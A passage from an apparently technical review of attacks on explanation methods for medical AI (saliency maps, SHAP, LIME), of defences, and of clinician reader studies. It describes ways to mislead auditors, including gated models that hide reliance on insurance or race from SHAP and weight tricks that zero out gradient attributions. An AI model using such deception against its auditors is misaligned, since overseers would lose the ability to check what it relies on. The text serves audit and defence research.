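SmoothGrad's SSIM hardly depends on how the image was altered. Its ρ stays between 0.75 and 0.78, and its ℓ2 distance between 9.5 and 9.6. On chest X-rays, speckle noise cut ResNet50's accuracy from 94% to 64%, but SmoothGrad's SSIM was 0.62, close to its 0.64 under attack.

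SmoothGrad's randomness is the most likely explanation. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and software that draws new noise for each run gives a slightly different map of the same image. If two runs on an unaltered skin image have an SSIM of about 0.62, the perturbations added almost nothing, and SmoothGrad is more robust to them than it appears from the table. An SSIM of 0.95 between the two runs would mean that most of the change came from the perturbations. Repetto and colleagues do not report rerunning SmoothGrad without a perturbation or fixing the random seed, so it is impossible to tell from their results which is the case.

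Running SmoothGrad twice on each of the 100 clean images and comparing the two maps would settle this question, and it would take little computation. The tester should then use the same noise draws for the attacked images as for the clean ones, so that only the image differs.

Random noise also makes the attack harder, because the attacker's search follows the gradient of the map, which changes with the new noise at every step. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, as with any random defence. When Repetto and colleagues raised the budget from 1/255 to 16/255, SmoothGrad's maps moved further from the originals, so randomness does not explain all of the change at large budgets.

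### Attacks compared with ordinary damage

JPEG compression changed ResNet50's plain saliency maps slightly more than the attack did, with an SSIM of 0.25 against 0.29. This does not show that compression is more dangerous, because it was not limited to 2/255 per pixel as the attack was. Compression also changed some of the predictions, in which case the map should change, whereas the attack kept every predicted label.

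But it is unclear how well the attack in this comparison worked. To improve an altered image, the search needs the derivative of the saliency map, which is itself a derivative of the class score. In a network of ReLU units, the class score is made up of linear pieces. The gradient is constant on each piece, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Attackers can get round this by replacing ReLU with a smooth function during the search. Repetto and colleagues do not mention such a step in their published algorithm.

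They also report no test with random changes of 2/255. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the fall in SSIM to 0.29 came from the search and how much any small change to the image would have caused. The transformer results are also ambiguous. For ViT on skin images, AttnLRP had an SSIM of 0.95 under attack, but 0.76 under JPEG compression and 0.72 under speckle noise. AttnLRP may be robust to small changes, or the search may have missed too many of the harmful ones.

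Grad-CAM++, by contrast, was more sensitive to the attack than to lower contrast. Its maps for ResNet50 barely changed when contrast was lowered, with an SSIM of 0.95, but the attack reduced the SSIM to 0.53. A tester who used only ordinary image damage would have rated this method as safe.

No method was best on every measure. Under ordinary damage, Grad-CAM++ usually had the best SSIM and ρ for convolutional networks, while SmoothGrad had the lowest ℓ2 distance. The ℓ2 distance favours sparse maps, because a broad bright region contributes many pixels to the sum. For transformers, LibraGrad had the higher ρ on most images and AttnLRP the lower ℓ2 distance.

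For ConvNeXt under ordinary damage, the results for DeepLIFT and input × gradient match to the last digit on all three datasets, so they should count only once. The software may have reduced DeepLIFT to the simpler method for this network, or someone may have copied the figures.

### An attack that needs only the screen

The attack used by Repetto and colleagues requires the model's internals. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe one that needs only what the software displays, the prediction and its explanation. It has three steps:

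1. Find the class that the model considers second most likely for the image, and pick another image that the model assigns to that class with the highest confidence.
2. Run the explanation method on the second image and select the values with the highest positive scores.
3. Blend those values into the first image at the same positions, so that each becomes (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the new one.

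The attack requires no search, so the attacker creates the altered image in one step. An employee who can see heat maps and has a collection of other patients' images could attempt it.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on everyday photographs with two networks and three explanation methods, using random noise as a control. The table shows how much the explanation from DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, changed as a percentage of the original map's total. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%.

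| α | Share of positive values blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B/16: attack | ViT-B/16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 110.6% | 96.4% | 188.8% | 122.0% |

The attack clearly beat noise on the transformer. On ResNet-18 its advantage was small, and it did worse than noise at every α when only 1% or 5% of the values were injected, which are the injections an observer is least likely to see. The ResNet-18 results therefore mainly show that DeepLIFT SHAP is unstable enough for noise alone to change its explanations.

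Larger injections also affected the prediction. In the last row, ResNet-18's confidence changed by about 17 percentage points and the transformer's by about 13, compared with less than half a point in the first row.

The attack may not work equally well on medical images. Blending two pixels that differ by half the brightness range changes one by about 4 of 256 grey levels at an α of 0.03, twice the budget of 2/255, and by about 19 at an α of 0.15. A radiologist would have to judge whether such changes are visible. In a model with two classes, "pneumonia" and "normal", the second most likely class for a healthy patient is always pneumonia, so the attack would blend the most informative parts of a pneumonia X-ray into a healthy one. If the map then changes, it may accurately reflect what is now in the image.

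### New prediction, same explanation

An attacker who changes a prediction may want the explanation to stay the same. In the case of the dermatologist who performed unnecessary procedures, suppose the insurer asked for a heat map as well as the model's diagnosis. The dermatologist would need an altered image that the model classifies as malignant, with a heat map that still marks the mole.

In the earlier linear model, changing every pixel by 2/255 raised the predicted risk from 12% to 87% but left the gradient map exactly the same, because the gradient for each pixel is its weight, which the attack does not change.

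Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness hardly helps to reveal the attack. A pixel with a brightness of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.01 has a score of 0.005. The attack changes that score by 0.00008, or 1.6%, which no one would see on a heat map, but 50,176 such changes together are enough to reverse the diagnosis.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, tested this on real images two years before Repetto and colleagues' study appeared. They used 191,229 chest X-rays, 7,022 brain MRI images and seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their measure is the prediction–saliency correlation (PSC), for which *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) sets out the calculation:

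PSC = correlation(change in prediction, change in saliency map)

The tester alters many images and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the prediction and the map change for each one. A PSC of 1 means the map changes in step with the prediction, and 0 means the changes have no linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues tested sensitivity with perturbations that change the prediction and robustness with perturbations that change the map.

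| Test on chest X-rays | Highest PSC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| Robustness | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Even at the highest sensitivity, changes in the prediction accounted for about 6% of the variation in the changes to the maps. For robustness, the share was between 1% and 2%.

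The PSC does not measure how large the changes are. Suppose attacks change four predictions by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the corresponding maps by 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The PSC is a perfect 1, even though the first map changed a lot and its prediction did not change. In the robustness test, if an attack keeps every prediction unchanged, there is almost no variation to correlate, so a low PSC is nearly inevitable. The tester should report the average size of both changes beside the PSC. The figures also come from deliberately altered images, so they do not show that maps and predictions are as weakly related on ordinary X-rays.

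Zhang and colleagues also attacked a commercial vendor's research prototype without knowing how its model worked, and lowered its AUC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency maps. It is unclear from the abstract whether this fall is relative or in percentage points, but the difference is small, since an AUC of 0.90 would fall to 0.82 or 0.81 respectively. This is the most practical result in the study, because a hospital that bought such a product would also have no access to its internals.

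Two radiologists then tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs of X-rays. They were right less than 44.8% of the time. If they had to choose one image from each pair, guessing would give 50%, so they could not see the difference.

Similar attacks work on physiological signals. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents TSEF, a method that pushes a classifier towards a label the attacker picks while keeping the explanation close to that of the original label. The tests covered four datasets, including electrocardiograms. Other attacks changed the predictions, but they usually changed the explanations too, which could warn an auditor. TSEF preserved the explanations better, even on the electrocardiograms, where many attacks easily changed the prediction.

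A hospital therefore can't use a familiar-looking explanation as evidence that nobody has tampered with the input. An unchanged explanation is suspicious only if someone knows the prediction has changed, and in routine use there is no unaltered copy of the input to compare against.

### Models built to mislead explanation methods

A developer can mislead auditors without altering any patient's data. The ripple in the first example gives a simple way to do it. Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the log-odds of death for each year of age, and the developer wants to conceal that it uses age. The developer replaces the age term with

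0.04 × age − 0.0064 × sin(2π × age)

Suppose a model adds 0.04 × age to a patient's log-odds, and someone changes that term to 0.04 × age − (0.04/(2π)) sin(2π × age). Hospitals record age in whole years, where the sine is zero, so every prediction stays the same. An 85-year-old still has log-odds 1 higher than a 60-year-old with the same results. But the term's derivative is now 0.04 − 0.04 cos(2π × age), which is zero at every whole number, so a gradient explanation would give age a score of 0 for every patient.

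An auditor can expose this trick by adding a year to a patient's age and rerunning the model, because the log-odds then rise by 0.04. Integrated Gradients would also reveal it. The same trick works for pixels, because images store brightness in discrete steps.

According to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Heo and colleagues achieved something similar in deep networks by training them to produce misleading attributions under methods such as Grad-CAM. Because the manipulation is in the weights, it can affect every patient's map. Such a model would probably pass Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check, because randomising the weights would destroy the false maps and the check counts a large change as a good sign. A rerun test would not catch it either, because the false map can be perfectly stable.

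An explanation can change even when the model's predictions stay the same. Pesce and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. Changing units has the same effect. Suppose a model gives body temperature a weight of 0.1 per degree. At 37 °C, multiplying input by gradient gives a score of 3.7. If the developer switches to kelvin and corrects the constant term, the temperature becomes 310 K and the score rises to 31, but the prediction is the same. A developer could therefore move temperature to the top of the list of features by choosing its units.

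Slack and colleagues exploited a different weakness in LIME and SHAP. Both methods query a model with altered versions of a patient's data, many of which do not resemble real records. LIME, for example, covers parts of an X-ray with grey patches that no scanner would produce, and SHAP can combine values that no patient could have. A dishonest developer can add code that recognises these artificial records and applies a harmless rule only to them.

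Suppose a model with ten inputs sets priorities for a care programme. For real patients, the priority is 0.9 with private insurance and 0.1 without. For records that look artificial, it is 0.9 with a high creatinine and 0.1 with a normal one. Half of all patients have private insurance, half have a high creatinine, and the two are unrelated. If the gate recognises every mixture of two patients' data, SHAP gives these scores:

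| Patient | Priority | Insurance | Creatinine | Each of the other eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, high creatinine | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Private insurance, normal creatinine | 0.9 | 0.08 | −0.32 | 0.08 |

An accurate explanation would give insurance 0.40 and every other feature 0 for both patients. For the first patient, SHAP instead attributes the whole difference from the average priority of 0.5 to creatinine, and nothing looks wrong. For the second patient, the SHAP scores must account for the real priority of 0.9, but the harmless rule gives 0.1. SHAP divides the missing 0.8 equally among all ten features, adding 0.08 to each, so creatinine gets −0.40 + 0.08 = −0.32. Eight unrelated features with identical scores of 0.08 should make an auditor suspicious. A developer could make such cases rare by choosing a harmless rule that usually agrees with the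 real one.

The gate is also harder to build than it looks in the example. If SHAP replaces only the patient's insurance, the new record may look exactly like a real patient's, and the gate will apply the real rule. The deception works best when the inputs are closely linked, as with weight and body mass index or neighbouring pixels, because the gate can then easily recognise when only some of them have been replaced.

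An auditor can use this limit by taking real records, changing only the suspect feature to another plausible value, and running the model again, rather than relying on the queries that LIME or SHAP generates. In the example, switching a patient from private to public insurance lowers the priority from 0.9 to 0.1, whatever the explanation shows. If other features would normally change with the suspect feature, the auditor should change those too, to keep the record realistic. The auditor has to suspect the right feature, which is easier for a table with ten columns than for an image.

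Testers can also check whether an explanation method finds a shortcut they planted. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) do this in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, using a network that classifies chest X-rays for COVID-19. They retrain it on poisoned images so that it associates a small added patch with a chosen label. The patch is either the same in every image or varied to imitate the range of artefacts in real scans. Because the testers know the network relies on the patch, they can measure how well each saliency map locates it without asking radiologists to outline anything.

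A good result shows that the method can reveal a simple shortcut in an honestly built network. It does not rule out manipulation in a vendor's model, which may contain a gate or weights trained to produce false maps. To check for these, the auditor needs to test the exact version the hospital will use, with inputs the vendor has not seen.

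## Defences for explanations

An explanation can mislead because the explanation software samples at random, because the model's gradient changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, or because a developer built the model to deceive. A remedy for one cause often doesn't fix the others. For example, running SHAP many times on a model built to deceive gives more consistent scores, but they are still wrong.

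### Averaging over noise and over runs

SmoothGrad's averaging works well on the earlier function x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(200x₁), whose gradient for x₁ swings between 3 and −1. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to x₁ and averaging the gradient gives

1 + 2 exp(−(200σ)²/2) cos(200x₁)

With σ = 0.02, the exponential is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The averaged gradient is then between 0.999 and 1.001 everywhere, and moving x₁ by a few grey levels no longer changes the explanation.

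This result assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies. With 50 copies, the average has a random error of about 0.2, so two runs on the same image could give 0.8 and 1.2. Cutting the error to 0.02 takes 5,000 copies. Reusing the same noise makes the runs identical, but an attacker who knows that noise can search for changes to the image that work against it.

Averaging also removes fine detail that the model uses. Suppose the ripple were 0.3 high instead of 0.01. Raising x₁ by 0.0157, or four grey levels in 256, could then lower the output by 0.58. The smoothed gradient would still be between 0.98 and 1.02, which suggests that a small increase in x₁ raises the output.

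For SHAP, the random error from the background patients shrinks with the square root of their number. Hwang and colleagues made the top-three lists more consistent by increasing the number of background patients from 100 to 1,600, a 16-fold increase that cuts this error to about a quarter.

Software can also run a method several times and show the average score with an interval. For the earlier patient, the creatinine score averages 0.09 and the heart rate score averages 0.08, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. A single run puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and an average of ten runs does so about 1% of the time. After ten runs, the 95% interval for the difference is typically about 0.001 to 0.019, which narrowly excludes zero. If the interval included zero, the screen should show the two features as tied. The interval covers only the method's randomness, so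 it can be narrow even if retraining the model would reverse the order.

### Querying the model with realistic inputs

LIME and SHAP query a model with records that no patient could have, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. One remedy is to use records closer to those of real patients. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, group similar records into clusters, then create new records by moving a patient's values about 5% of the way towards the central record of a neighbouring cluster. For example, if the patient weighs 70 kg with a BMI of 24 and the central record is 90 kg with a BMI of 30, the new record is 71 kg with a BMI of 24.3. Weight and BMI rise together, so the new record is plausible. Vascotto and colleagues use these records to measure stability. LIME could use them too, but the study did not test them against an attacker.

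In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) avoid artificial images by giving a convolutional network the whole image and setting to zero the internal values that come from the part it should ignore. To test the explanations, they pasted the smallest set of pixels that preserved a prediction onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the network gave the same answer. Their method did 30–40% better than others on average. On backgrounds taken from other photographs, however, the network gave the same answer only about 20% of the time at the strictest setting. The tests used everyday photographs and did not measure resistance to attack. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a hospital cannot use it on a product that it can only query.

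Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026), in *Med-CAM*, used medical images, including skin photographs and brain MRI. For each image, they train a small network to find the smallest area that preserves the diagnosis when random content replaces everything else. Their evidence is mostly example images, and they did not test the method against attacks. On tissue slides, the classifier's average confidence rose from 85% to 96% when it saw only the selected area. A faithful explanation should reproduce the model's confidence, so this rise, which Suhail and colleagues present as an improvement, suggests that masking hid evidence against the diagnosis or that the outline of the selected area added evidence for it.

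### Combining explanations

Another idea is to combine several explanations in the hope that an attacker cannot forge them all. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score in *SHLIME*. They tested the method on COMPAS, a US dataset on criminal reoffending, using Slack and colleagues' deceptive models, in which the gate hides the use of race.

The researchers varied the gate's accuracy, measured by its F1 score on a scale from 0 to 1. SHAP's explanations began to worsen gradually at a score of about 0.5, while LIME's held up until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly. SHLIME's explanations stayed more than 80% accurate until about 0.75 and then worsened gradually.

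Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a gate to fool SHLIME itself, so its advantage may disappear against an attacker who knows about it. Multiplying the scores helps such an attacker, because the product is zero if either score is zero. In the earlier care-programme example, SHAP gave private insurance a score of 0 for the first patient. SHLIME would also give it 0, even if LIME had exposed the model's reliance on insurance. Two negative scores also multiply to a positive one, so a feature that lowers the risk according to both methods would appear to raise it.

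Using several explanation methods also does not guarantee that at least one will be unaffected by an attack. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, built image models with a hidden trigger that falsified the explanations of three methods at once.

Vascotto and colleagues average explanations across models. They trained a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network on each of five public datasets, including a small cancer dataset with 50 test cases. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between a case's explanation and the explanations of slightly altered copies of that case.

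| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Neural network | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 83% | 81% | 98% | 85% |
| Bank marketing | 52% | 74% | 79% | 66% |
| Adult income | 61% | 89% | 85% | 75% |

On all five datasets, the averaged explanation was less stable than that of the best single model. It also does not describe any model the hospital uses. If the neural network makes the prediction, a doctor needs to know what that network relied on. Averaging can also hide strong disagreement between models. Vascotto and colleagues point out that scores of 1, 1 and −2 average to zero, which makes the feature look irrelevant although every model uses it. They tested only ordinary perturbations, not attacks.

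### Smoother models

Developers can instead train or modify the model so that its gradient changes less abruptly. Many networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input passes zero. Softplus is a smooth replacement:

Softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

With β = 8, the slope of softplus rises gradually, from 0.31 at x = −0.1 to 0.69 at x = 0.1. A smaller β makes the network smoother but changes it more. Noppel considers softplus better than SmoothGrad because it needs one pass through the network instead of one for every noisy copy. But with softplus, attackers don't have to smooth the network themselves for their search, a step that Noppel's own attacks include.

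Another approach adds a penalty on curvature to the training loss. For plain gradients, the change in the explanation cannot exceed the total curvature along the path between two inputs. In the sine example, the curvature reaches 400, so over a distance of 0.0157 the gradient can change by at most 400 × 0.0157 = 6.3. It changes by 4, from 3 to −1. If training cut the maximum curvature to 10, the limit over the same distance would be 0.16. The full curvature matrix for an image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 2.5 billion entries, so developers estimate the curvature or penalise large weights instead. The limit does not automatically apply to other explanation methods, such as Grad-CAM.

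A third kind of penalty acts directly on the explanations by comparing each training image's map with that of an altered copy. A model that produced the same map for every image would avoid this penalty entirely. Noppel therefore also penalises maps that differ from the original model's.

Noppel tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 photographs with Grad-CAM. The attacks had full access to each defended model, a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps, and he tuned their settings to each model. One attack kept the prediction and tried to make the map show a square. Three standard forms of adversarial training reduced its success rate to 0%, although they used only attacks against predictions. Five of the six defences designed for explanations failed. Adversarial training that also targeted explanations took about six times as long as the standard kind.

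This is the best evidence here for a defence against an attacker who knows the model, but it does not cover medical images or explanation methods other than Grad-CAM. Two of the specialised defences, ATEX and CRC, used published settings, and those for ATEX came from a different network. The result may not apply to plain gradients, because Grad-CAM averages gradients over a whole feature map, which probably makes it less sensitive to ripples like the one in the sine example.

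Noppel also points out that a defence against one attacker can help another. The dermatologist in the earlier example wants a false diagnosis with an unchanged heat map, which is easier to get from a model trained to keep its maps unchanged. A defence for explanations therefore has to protect predictions too. In Noppel's tests, standard adversarial training kept accuracy above 40% under attacks on predictions, while ATEX and CRC left it below 10%.

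### Robust models and a surgeon's annotations

In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) examined whether robust models also give more plausible explanations of bone X-rays. They took five robust networks and one standard network, all trained on everyday photographs, and retrained only the last layer to detect fractures. They then measured how many expert-marked fracture points fell within the top 5% of pixels in each explanation map. A random map would cover about 5% of the points.

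| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 4/255 | Points covered, plain saliency | Points covered, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2% | 87.0% | 31.7% | 29.1% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 82.2% | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| NIG | 97.6% | 79.5% | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| Revisiting | 99.0% | 78.9% | 33.3% | 26.3% |
| Light | 98.6% | 69.4% | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| Standard | 93.5% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 3.6% |

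The experts annotated 69 X-rays and reviewed the maps for only ten. The paper describes these experts inconsistently, mentioning one orthopaedic surgeon, a radiologist and two orthopaedic surgeons in different places, and it does not report how well the annotators agreed. The 69 X-rays were all the fractured test images left after the team removed duplicates and rotated copies. About half of the 506 test images showed fractures, so the accuracies are also based on far fewer than 506 independent images.

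Najafi and colleagues write that their findings "prove" that robust models give explanations better aligned with clinically meaningful areas. The study is too small to prove this, and it includes only one standard network, which was the least accurate on clean images. Among the robust networks, the fourth most robust had the highest coverage with plain saliency. Coverage, like the radiologists' ratings of adversarially trained models described earlier, measures plausibility. The team attacked the predictions but did not measure how far an attacker could change the maps.

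### What a certified explanation proves

A certificate for an explanation, like one for a prediction, rules out every attack within a stated limit. Early certificates guaranteed a minimum overlap between the explanation maps before and after a change to the input. For example, a certificate might guarantee that at least 700 of the top 1,000 pixels stay in the top 1,000 after any change within the limit, but which pixels stay could differ from one change to another.

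Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and compute a map for each.
2. In every map, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel if one label's true frequency exceeds a threshold τ with high confidence. Otherwise, give no answer for that pixel.

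The labels of all certified pixels then stay the same for any change shorter than R = σΦ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.9, this radius is 0.32. A change of 2/255 in every pixel is much longer, at the 1.76 given earlier, so this certificate would not cover the attacks on explanations that Repetto and colleagues ran. Inside that radius, the certificate holds even against an attacker who knows how it works.

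Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five networks for everyday photographs and used no medical data. LRP and RISE gave the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. LRP passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer, while RISE hides random parts of the image and records the output.

The certificate applies to the smoothed, two-level map, so the hospital has to display that map. It does not show that the map is faithful to the model, since the fixed patch described earlier would have every pixel certified at any radius. To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues also delete the certified pixels and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

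A certified map does not protect the prediction either. In the earlier linear model, an attack reversed the diagnosis without changing the gradient map. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) addresses this problem for models that take a vote over random groups of features. If an attacker changes the prediction by altering at most T features, the method guarantees that at least a certain number of the altered features will be among those it reports as most important.

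The guarantee works because altering a feature affects only the votes of groups that contain it. Suppose a model has 100 features and takes a vote over 1,000 random groups of ten. If an attacker alters three features, only about 270 groups contain any of them, and only those groups' votes can change. This makes the altered features hard to hide. The guarantee does not apply to an ordinary network that makes one prediction from all its inputs.

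*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a sound model and a compromised one that get identical results on every certificate for predictions, including accuracy and calibration. The two models differ in accuracy once deployed, and the explanation certificate also distinguishes them. This certificate sets a lower bound on faithfulness and an upper bound on instability, so an explanation that always highlights the same patch should fail it. The bounds come from conformal methods, which use a set of calibration cases and normally assume that new cases resemble them, but an attacker can choose cases that don't.

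*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies only that the same k inputs receive the most attention from one part of a transformer throughout a set of perturbations. Attention weights show where that part gets its information, but they may not reflect how much each input contributed to the prediction.

### Interpretable models instead

Developers can avoid needing a separate explanation method by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short scoring rule or a regression with a few inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, arguing that a separate explanation of a complicated model cannot be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself.

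The earlier creatinine model shows the advantages of a readable model. It adds 0.02 to the log-odds of death for every µmol/L above 80, so a result of 128 contributes exactly 0.96. Rerunning the calculation gives the same number, and a gate or a sine term would be visible in the formula. Doctors can also spot harmful rules. For example, a readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Doctors could see that term and remove it before anyone used the model to decide who should go home.

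But the choice between equally accurate models can be as arbitrary here as it was for the retrained copies that relied on creatinine or urea. Suppose urea averages 5 mmol/L and, in nearly all patients, rises by 1 mmol/L for every 16 µmol/L rise in creatinine. A model that adds 0.32 for every mmol/L of urea above 5 predicts as well as the creatinine model. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine of 128 µmol/L and a urea of 8 mmol/L, both models give a risk of 12%. One attributes the extra risk to creatinine and the other to urea, and both explanations are exact.

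The choice of model matters for patients whose urea and creatinine diverge. If dehydration raises the same patient's urea to 11 but leaves creatinine at 128, the creatinine model still predicts 12%, while the urea model predicts 25%. A validation set with few such patients would not show which model is right.

Being interpretable also does not make a model's predictions robust, as the linear image model showed. That model's explanation is exact, but it consists of 50,176 weights, too many for a doctor to read. The case for interpretable models is therefore strongest for tabular data with few inputs. A developer with such data can fit a readable model first and use a more complicated one only if it predicts clearly better on new patients. The developer can then refit the readable model on 100 random resamples of the patients to see how arbitrary its explanation is. If creatinine appears in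 55 of the refitted models and urea in the other 45, the choice between them was mostly chance.

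## Whether clinicians notice a wrong prediction or explanation

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch errors that other defences miss. A clinician can catch a wrong prediction without noticing that the image was tampered with. Radiologists in Zhang and colleagues' study could not identify the altered X-rays, but they could still have read them correctly and disagreed with the model. Errors caused by forged CT scans are harder to catch because the doctor, like the model, sees a tumour. A test of human review therefore measures how often clinicians reach the right answer when the model is wrong.

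### The comparisons a test needs

In a reader study, clinicians judge cases with known answers, and the tester randomly assigns what the software shows them.

| What clinicians see | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The patient's data only | How well they do alone |
| A correct prediction | How much good advice helps |
| A wrong prediction | How much bad advice harms |
| A wrong prediction with an explanation | Whether the explanation helps them catch the error |
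| A correct prediction with an explanation | Whether the explanation makes them reject good advice |

Without the last comparison, an explanation that made doctors distrust every prediction would look like a success.

Two rates summarise the results: the share of wrong advice that clinicians accept when their own first answer was right, and the share of right advice that they reject when their first answer was wrong. Average accuracy can hide both. Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of 1,000 decisions and a model is right in 90%. They disagree on 200 decisions, and the model is right in 150 of them. If the clinicians always followed the model, their accuracy would rise to 90%, even though they would accept wrong advice in all 50 cases where their own first answer was right.

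| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected | 90 of 150 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Final accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The heat map in this example makes doctors agree with the model more often, whether the model is right or wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but doctors miss most of the errors they would have caught without the heat map.

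To calculate these rates, the tester has to record each clinician's answer before showing the prediction. Answering first may itself protect clinicians against wrong advice. If the hospital's software will show the prediction immediately, the test should include a group that sees it immediately, and compare that group's accuracy with that of clinicians who read the same cases without the prediction.

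### What the imaging studies measured

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of medical images. Almost two-thirds (33) had ten or fewer evaluators. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 20 of 22 studies found them clinically useful. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer when predictions were wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

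More trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with AI without explanations. Neither increase shows whether the dermatologists would have rejected a wrong diagnosis from the model.

In one of the two studies with harmful results, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the software added detail to its explanations. In the other, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time. Ud Din and colleagues describe this figure once as compliance on deliberately wrong cases and once as compliance with predictions in general. Following the model that often would be alarming on deliberately wrong cases, but could be appropriate across all predictions if the model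 was usually right.

The review also mentions a larger experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions on mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers made these explanations by hand, so poor explanation software cannot have caused this result.

### Neurosurgeons and brain tumours

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to grade brain tumours on up to 25 MRI scans each. The doctors first graded each scan unaided, then could change their answer after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heat map. Their average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map could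 easily be due to chance (P = 0.35).

The published counts show what happened when the model was right and when it was wrong:

| | Decisions | Doctor right alone | Right with prediction | Right with prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 670 | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Model wrong | 89 | 50 | 42 | 43 |

(Accuracy calculated from these counts is slightly lower than the averages, which give a doctor who stopped after two scans as much weight as one who read all 25.)

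When doctors saw only the prediction, they accepted wrong advice in 8 of the 50 decisions (16%) where they had first been right. They rejected correct advice in 58 of the 94 decisions (62%) where they had first been wrong. Their average accuracy still rose by five points.

When the model was wrong, the heat map barely helped doctors, leading them to correct three answers but change two others from right to wrong. Across all scans, doctors changed 13 answers after seeing the heat map, four of them for the worse. The often-quoted figure that 31% of changes prompted by explanations were wrong comes from these 13 changes, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 10% to 60%.

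The doctors were also less useful as a safeguard than one would expect from their overall accuracy. Without the model's help, they were wrong in 14% of decisions on scans the model graded correctly and 44% of decisions on scans it graded incorrectly, so the scans the model got wrong were often hard for people too. After seeing the prediction and the heat map, they gave the right grade in just under half of the decisions where the model was wrong.

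All 89 of those decisions concern only three scans, because the model misread just three of the 25. Jin and colleagues also question the recorded diagnosis for one of those three. A test of wrong advice needs many different wrong cases, which adding more doctors would not provide. Researchers usually have to include more wrong cases than the model would produce in practice, but participants who meet frequent errors may become more careful than they would be at work.

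### Explanations in words

In a larger experiment, Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). Each person saw one of four displays, and the model was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
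|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The written explanation still gave the best average accuracy, and by these figures it would remain best unless the model was wrong on more than about 38% of images. A developer who chose the display by average accuracy would therefore pick the one that made clinicians most likely to accept the model's errors. If an attacker alters the images so that the model fails on all of them, only the last column applies.

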